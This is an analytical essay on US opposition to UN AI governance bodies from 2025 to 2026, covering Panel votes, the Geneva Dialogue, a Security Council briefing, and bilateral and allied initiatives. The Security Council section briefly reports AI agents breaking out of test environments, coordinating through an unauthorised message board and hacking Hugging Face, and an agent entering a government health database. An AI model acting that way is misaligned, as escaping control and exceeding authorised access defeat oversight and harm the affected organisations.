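Britain's reply came closest to addressing the American complaint about transparency. The British representative said the Panel's legitimacy would depend on trust in its independence and rigour. He asked the Panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

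Ukraine abstained because it objected to one member of the Panel, the Russian expert Andrei Neznamov, not because it partly agreed with the United States. It supported the Panel itself and had joined the statement that Cyprus read out. Its representative said that Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised concerns about a conflict of interest.

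Only 121 of the 193 members took part in the vote, far fewer than the 177 that had voted on L.46. States miss votes for various reasons, and those that fall too far behind on their UN dues lose their vote. The low turnout may mean that many governments did not consider the appointments very important, but only Paraguay joined the US in voting against them. Israel, which had opposed L.46 alongside the US, backed the Panel.

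The vote had no practical effect on the Panel, whose members began their terms the same day. But it put the US objection on record, which the administration had failed to do in August, and meant that no one could claim the whole Assembly had agreed on the Panel's members. The US had not given up on UN posts in general. At the start of the same meeting, the Assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to the UN's inspection unit.

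### The Geneva Dialogue

The Global Dialogue met in full for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. The US took part even though it had called the Dialogue an overreach five months earlier and Trump had, according to Nextgov, directed officials to withdraw from several international bodies and slash funding for others.

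The US kept its participation "at the working level", according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, gave the American statement on the second day, in a session to which many countries, including Germany, India, Singapore and the United Kingdom, sent ministers.

Strickland spoke mainly about getting people to use AI. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, she said governments could help by using AI well themselves and by building public trust, partly through accountability when people misuse it. Like Kratsios in his New Delhi speech, she also discussed a national framework from Congress and sharing American AI with partner countries.

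Her most distinctive claim was that voluntary cooperation between government and industry is the only approach to AI security that can keep up with new problems without stifling innovation. Her reason was that industry has intimate knowledge of the state and direction of AI development, and government does not. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (Richardson, 2026), an attendee's account, also highlights this point about how much companies know.

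The claim matched the administration's domestic policy. In June Trump had signed an executive order under which developers can choose to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence, according to Tanner and colleagues. However, if governments know much less than companies about what is coming, as Strickland argued, that is a reason to consult companies, but it could equally be a reason to require them to share what they know.

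Strickland did not repeat the administration's rejection of global governance or mention the UN, the Panel or the Dialogue, though the transcript breaks off in her last sentence.

Other speakers in the session disagreed about how much international governance they wanted, so an American official could have found both allies and opponents among them. The Dutch minister wanted national frameworks that could work together and said this did not mean "one rulebook for the world". Indonesia's minister rejected a one-size-fits-all approach and asked for "capacity before compliance". But Mali called for an international framework with clear rules, and Bahrain said it was leading exploratory work on a possible global AI treaty.

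### The Security Council briefing of September 2026

As president of the Security Council in September 2026, France convened a ministerial briefing on frontier AI (the most advanced models) on the 23rd. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes the briefing as the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including the possibility that people lose control of it.

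Recent events had made that possibility less abstract. In July, a group of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. On the day of the briefing, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

To justify the Council's involvement, France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain expertise in biology, chemistry and cyber operations that can serve peaceful or harmful ends. A technology that spreads the ability to make weapons would fall within the Council's remit.

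The invited speakers made more specific requests. Yoshua Bengio, who had briefed the Council a year earlier and was now co-chair of the Scientific Panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also called for licensing frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

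Three executives of American AI companies also spoke. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier models, and for secure channels for governments and technical experts to warn each other about new threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to check each other's commitments, and common tests for misuse and loss of control. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face proposed requiring companies to share full records of what their AI agents do.

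ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) describes the heads of AI companies as pleading with the UN to set controls on their technology. That description is a little stronger than the proposals in Xinhua's account, which were mostly for shared standards, testing and reporting. Delangue warned against letting frightening stories about AI drive decisions, a complaint similar to Kratsios's in New Delhi, but he still wanted stronger global standards.

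Their requests were awkward for the administration. Strickland had told governments in Geneva that industry understood AI best, but leading American companies were now asking for more international coordination than their government wanted. The administration can answer with Kratsios's New Delhi argument about dominant companies, which might welcome international standards because smaller rivals would find them harder to meet. That argument doesn't explain Delangue's position very well, because he complained that power was concentrated in a few companies and asked for more open-source AI.

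The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, disagreed, as they had a year earlier. China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says Beijing does not oppose international oversight within the UN. Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and he applied this to the Council as well as other forums.

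Kratsios's wording was milder than his total rejection in 2025. He warned about where dialogue might drift, which implied that the dialogue could go on. In New Delhi he had urged governments not to join "purely symbolic" efforts, but since then the US had sent an official to Geneva. The Center on International Cooperation also notes a narrow deal between the US and China on AI incidents, so the administration was willing to address some of the same risks directly with its main rival.

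Kratsios's speech softened the administration's attitude to discussing AI at the UN, but not its opposition to the UN governing it. He would clearly object to Bengio's licensing proposal if an international body issued the licences. It is less clear whether he would treat common definitions, shared tests or a system for reporting incidents as dialogue or as the beginning of governance. The US could use the idea of drift to object to any of them because of what they might later become, as it had objected to L.46.

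### US actions on AI at the UN, August 2025 to September 2026

Vote counts give the states in favour, against and abstaining, in that order.

| Date | Text or meeting | US action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | Resolution 79/325, creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue | Requested no vote | Adopted by consensus |
| 6 November 2025 | L.46 on military AI, First Committee | Voted against | Approved, 166–5–5 |
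| 1 December 2025 | L.46 on military AI, General Assembly | Voted against | Adopted, 167–5–5 |
| 1 December 2025 | AI in nuclear command systems, General Assembly | Voted against | Adopted, 118–9–44 |
| 1 December 2025 | Lethal autonomous weapons, General Assembly | Voted against | Adopted, 164–6–7 |
| 12 February 2026 | Appointment of the Scientific Panel's 40 members | Requested a vote and voted against | Appointed, 117–2–2 |
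| 6–7 July 2026 | Global Dialogue, Geneva | Sent a senior adviser, who spoke | Discussion only |
| 23 September 2026 | Security Council briefing on frontier AI | Warned against a drift toward global governance | Discussion only |

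## Do the US objections hold, and what has rejection gained or cost?

American officials mainly object that the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI go beyond the UN's proper role, that UN rules would slow innovation, and that UN forums help China. When Kratsios addressed the Security Council in September 2025, the new bodies had no record against which to test these claims. By late 2026 the Panel had published its first report, the Dialogue had met in full, and China had founded its own AI organisation.

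### Do the Panel and the Dialogue overreach?

Lovelace told the General Assembly that the UN should not "regulate or stifle" technologies like AI. Neither body has the power to do so. UN News (2026) describes the Panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory", which matches the terms the Assembly set for it. It is also hard to argue that the Assembly had no right to create these bodies. The UN Charter requires it to initiate studies and make recommendations on economic and social cooperation, and in 2024 the US itself chose the Assembly as the place to agree on principles for AI.

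A better argument is that the bodies' experts may move from describing evidence to telling governments what to do, and that some governments may then treat the advice as the accepted standard. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published on 1 July 2026, gives this worry a little support.

Most of the report is a survey of research on what AI can do, who builds it, and how it affects jobs, health, security and human rights. The Panel's members left out military AI, as their mandate requires, and were frank about gaps in the evidence. They could not say, for example, whether AI's productivity gains on single tasks will add up across a whole economy, or how far AI raises the risk of a deliberately created pandemic. But in several places they went beyond describing evidence:

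- They wrote that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to make safer chatbots and to test them more strictly.
- They concluded that AI agents, which act with little supervision, "demand action" from institutions, including new approaches to liability and incident reporting.
- They wanted governance to address the economic and technical infrastructure that makes disinformation profitable. Vance, who sees such policies as censorship, would probably object to this most.
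- They called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, and wrote that Guterres's proposed global fund for AI might help poorer countries.

The Panel also assumed that the UN is the leading global forum for cross-border risks on this scale. Neither the Trump administration nor Biden's diplomats accepted that assumption.

American officials could fairly call these passages prescriptive, but the passages are a small part of a nearly 60-page report and leave every decision to governments. The members also argued against some restrictions, warning that a ban on all generative AI for minors would hinder useful applications in education and health care. Guterres went further than the Panel. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), he urged leaders to use the evidence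 "to act together, and without delay".

Lovelace's complaint about transparency is better founded. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel. They instead adopted a vague resolution that does not explain how the Panel should set its working rules. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, member states decide those rules together and approve the summaries for policymakers. Developing countries wanted a similar but looser link between governments and the AI Panel, but rich countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence the experts. Closer supervision by governments would make the Panel more accountable, but it would also give China and Russia a say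 in its work, which the US would probably like even less.

Oweke is also unsure that the Panel can stay independent of business, since four of its 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies. That concern is reasonable, but those members' jobs also suggest that the Panel is not cut off from American industry.

### Could non-binding texts slow innovation?

A non-binding UN text can slow innovation only if someone with legal or commercial power turns it into a requirement, which could happen in several ways.

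UN recommendations on AI could take practical effect through technical standards. The Panel wrote that the UN could play a "critical role in coordinating global standards" for open-source AI, with harmonised safety benchmarks. If a body such as the ITU made these benchmarks a formal standard, they could acquire legal weight, because World Trade Organization rules require members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. UN recommendations could also take effect through public procurement. A health ministry could refuse to buy an AI system that had not passed a test recommended in a UN text, and a large company could absorb the cost of the test more easily than a start-up.

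National laws could matter most. The Panel cites UN research showing that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. A government with few AI experts has good reason to copy a text issued under the UN's name. If dozens of governments copied the same badly designed rule, American companies would face it in dozens of markets, and the countries that adopted it might get useful AI later than they otherwise would. This is the best case for Kratsios's argument that a focus on speculative risks could shut poorer countries out of the AI economy.

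However, governments can copy each other's rules without the UN. The laws Vance attacked in Paris were the EU's, and a US vote at the UN doesn't stop other countries from imitating them. Common texts can also make business easier. The Panel describes countries' AI laws as having "fundamentally contradictory rules and compliance costs", and a company would usually rather pass one test than 30. That may be partly why Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for shared standards and tests.

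In public, the administration has supported its case on innovation more with predictions than with examples of products that UN texts have held back. Any slowdown so far has been too small to see in the Panel's figures. The largest cloud companies, which are mostly American, spent roughly $150 billion on capital investment in 2023, and the Panel expected them to spend $770 billion in 2026. These figures don't settle the matter, because spending might have grown even faster without the UN's resolutions, and governments could take years to copy a text into law.

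Supporters of international rules also lack strong evidence. The Panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instruments, from laws to voluntary company commitments, and found only limited evidence about how well they work in practice. So nobody can yet show that a UN text would make AI much safer if governments copied it.

### Does China gain from UN forums?

CSIS argues that Beijing sees UN-based governance as a chance to reduce the US lead in AI and win goodwill, particularly among developing countries. The US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%, but each has one vote in the General Assembly. Rules made by consensus would therefore reduce American influence even if China had no special control over them.

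Guterres has also given the administration some grounds for suspicion. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based there. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the founding members, and "global governance on AI" among the organisation's aims. Guterres attended the signing. The next day, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called WAICO a "natural development" of a plan that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had proposed in 2023.

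Critics of the US position think the US is making the problem worse. CSIS predicted in 2025 that the US rejection would reinforce a "leadership vacuum" that China appeared ready to fill. WAICO's founding fits that prediction but doesn't prove it. Xi's plan predates the US-led resolution of March 2024, so China was pursuing its own arrangements even when the US was active at the UN. WAICO might also be a sign that China was not getting everything it wanted from UN forums.

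There is little sign that China dominates the Panel. China has two members, as does the US, and the co-chairs come from Canada and the Philippines. The Panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropy, for money and other support. The report praises Chinese open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, but it also warns that AI has expanded the capacity for mass surveillance and "societal control", and that concentrated power over AI could enable "authoritarian capture". Beijing would be unlikely to include those warnings if it controlled the text. CSIS likewise says China's heavy investment in international standards bodies has had mixed results.

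The US is right about China's intentions, but it hasn't shown that the Panel serves them. If China did try to steer the Panel or the Dialogue, the US could resist more effectively by taking part at a senior level than by sending an adviser to Geneva.

### The September 2026 call for international oversight

The most ambitious push for international control of AI in 2026 came from American allies. On 21 September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a two-page paper arguing that AI must remain under human control. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes how Støre recruited other leaders by text message, including Mark Carney of Canada, who replied within ten minutes.

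The signatories asked for mandatory safety testing of frontier models, shared incident reporting and possibly a new international institution with UN backing, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). More countries joined during the week, so the reported totals differ. *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) reported 20 countries on 21 September. A day later, the version of the call on the Dutch government's website had the support of 21 countries and the European Commission, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). By 25 September there were 26 countries, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). Neither the US nor China joined.

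The call created no law or institution, but democracies led it, so Washington can't dismiss all demands for international oversight as an authoritarian project. These governments also don't need a majority in the General Assembly to act. If they each made safety tests compulsory, American companies would have to pass the tests to sell in those countries, and the US would have had little influence over what the tests required.

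Støre thought the US president cared only about beating China. American officials would reply that the US has to stay ahead because China would not respect rules that slowed everyone else down. That is a serious objection to any agreement without inspections, but a weaker one to the Panel, which does not require any country to slow down.

### Is the objection to AI governance or to the UN?

The administration opposed much at the UN that had nothing to do with AI. In March 2025 the US cast the only vote in the General Assembly against creating an International Day of Hope. That month an American diplomat told the Assembly that the US "rejects and denounces" the Sustainable Development Goals. Those goals were the central theme of the AI resolution the US had written a year earlier, so the new administration would have had trouble supporting that text whatever it thought about AI.

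The US vote against the AI Panel's members followed a series of withdrawals from international organisations. Trump ordered the US out of the World Health Organization on his first day back in office in January 2025, and announced its departure from UNESCO that July. In January 2026, five weeks before the vote, he signed a memorandum withdrawing the US from 66 international organisations, including 31 UN bodies. The list included the intergovernmental panels on climate change and biodiversity, which Oweke treats as institutions similar to the AI Panel.

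General hostility to the UN explains only part of the US position. The US stayed in the ITU and accepted the UN's new mechanism on cybersecurity. Biden's diplomats, who weren't hostile to the UN, had also shared some of the doubts about new bodies for AI. The administration's dislike of the UN probably explains why it turned those doubts into opposing votes and total rejection. Competition with China better explains why it singled out AI as something that international bodies must not control.

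### Pax Silica and technology exports

The administration has put more effort into alliances built around American technology, which supporters see as the better alternative to the UN. In the Washington Examiner's *The ascent of AI diplomacy* (2025), the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye recommends deeper bilateral alliances with trusted partners that combine market access with infrastructure investment. His model is the technology agreement that the US and the United Kingdom announced in September 2025, which covers joint research on drug discovery and quantum computing as well as large American investments in Britain. Laye compares UN control of AI to handing the internet to an international tribunal. That would be a good argument against a global regulator, but it is much weaker against a panel that writes reports.

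The main group is Pax Silica, a US-led coalition to secure supply chains for advanced AI. It had about two dozen members by August 2026, including Japan, Australia and South Korea. At its second summit, in Washington on 25 June, Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity, under which governments would treat AI mainly as a source of growth. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he promoted "innovation sovereignty", the idea that a country should be able to contribute to future breakthroughs without having to build every part of the technology itself. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau said at the same event that more than 20 countries supported the initiative. He also spoke of a "myth of AI global governance" in the UN and WAICO, treating a universal body and a Chinese-led one as much the same.

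In August the State Department drafted a letter to warn 35 countries that had joined American AI initiatives not to join China's rival framework as well (Stanciuc, *Pax Silica*, 2026). Kazakhstan had already joined both the American and Chinese groups, and China criticised the US for forcing countries to take sides (*US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race*, 2026).

This is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's defence in New Delhi of national self-determination. The administration can reply that it is free to choose its own partners and has security reasons for keeping advanced technology away from Chinese networks. But the letter would limit a smaller country's choices more directly than anything the Panel has written.

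The group has continued to become more ambitious. According to *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) in Bureaucracy Times, a little-known news site, the US and nine partners signed another declaration in San Francisco, with a proposed $250 million fund, though it was unclear who would pay for it.

### The arrangement with China on AI incidents

On 25 September 2026, two days after the Security Council briefing, the White House announced an arrangement on AI with China. Trump had just hosted Xi for a state visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which have almost the same terms:

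- a dialogue between the two governments on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November
- a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents.

The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

The two countries had worked towards this for months. They agreed in principle on an AI dialogue when Trump visited China in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Before the September summit, economic officials met in New York to discuss sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

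The arrangement is narrow. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the leaders ended the summit without a formal AI agreement. The published terms do not define an incident or require either side to report one. The channel could still be useful in an emergency if officials on both sides answer quickly and believe each other, which may be easier in private than at the UN.

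A bilateral channel between Washington and Beijing offers much less to everyone else. It would not have given Australia any right to information when Australia learned that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health database. Bengio proposed a shared reporting system for cases like that. The two approaches could work together, with the bilateral channel handling urgent warnings and the wider system collecting lessons from incidents.

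### What has rejection gained and cost so far?

The US has gained partners for its own projects and kept its freedom to set AI policy, but it's not clear that it had to reject the UN bodies to do either. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue could stop American exports, Pax Silica or the US talks with China. China takes part in the UN process while building its own organisation, and the US could have done the same.

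The observed costs are also modest. The US lost several votes by large margins, but American experts still sit on the Panel and American executives still address the Security Council. CSIS predicted that the US rejection would make the Dialogue less relevant, but other countries still attended, and interest in AI at the UN has grown. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate of September 2026 mentioned AI, whereas five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier.

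It is unclear whether the Dialogue can achieve much. Its co-chairs finished their first cycle on 8 September with an 18-page summary that identified areas of agreement. Joris de Mooij argues in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) that including everyone makes the forum legitimate but also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every country will accept. Kratsios would say this is what he meant by "purely symbolic" efforts. The Panel has a better claim to practical value because, as the Assembly opened in September, it published a brief on the Hugging Face attack, which gave governments without their own AI experts an account of what had happened.

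### Trump's statements in autumn 2026

Trump's comments on AI varied during the autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026). Later that month he called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted this even with Xi's position and described the White House and its allies as isolated in wanting AI to accelerate without government ground rules.

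Trump then softened his tone. On 4 October he announced a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026). In early November he said, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the US far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that although AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

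By early December there was no public sign that any of this had changed US policy towards the Panel or the Dialogue. Trump had become more willing to admit that AI needed some controls, but he hadn't proposed a UN role in setting them. His condition about China also points towards direct talks with Beijing, because guardrails that both countries accepted would not put the US behind.
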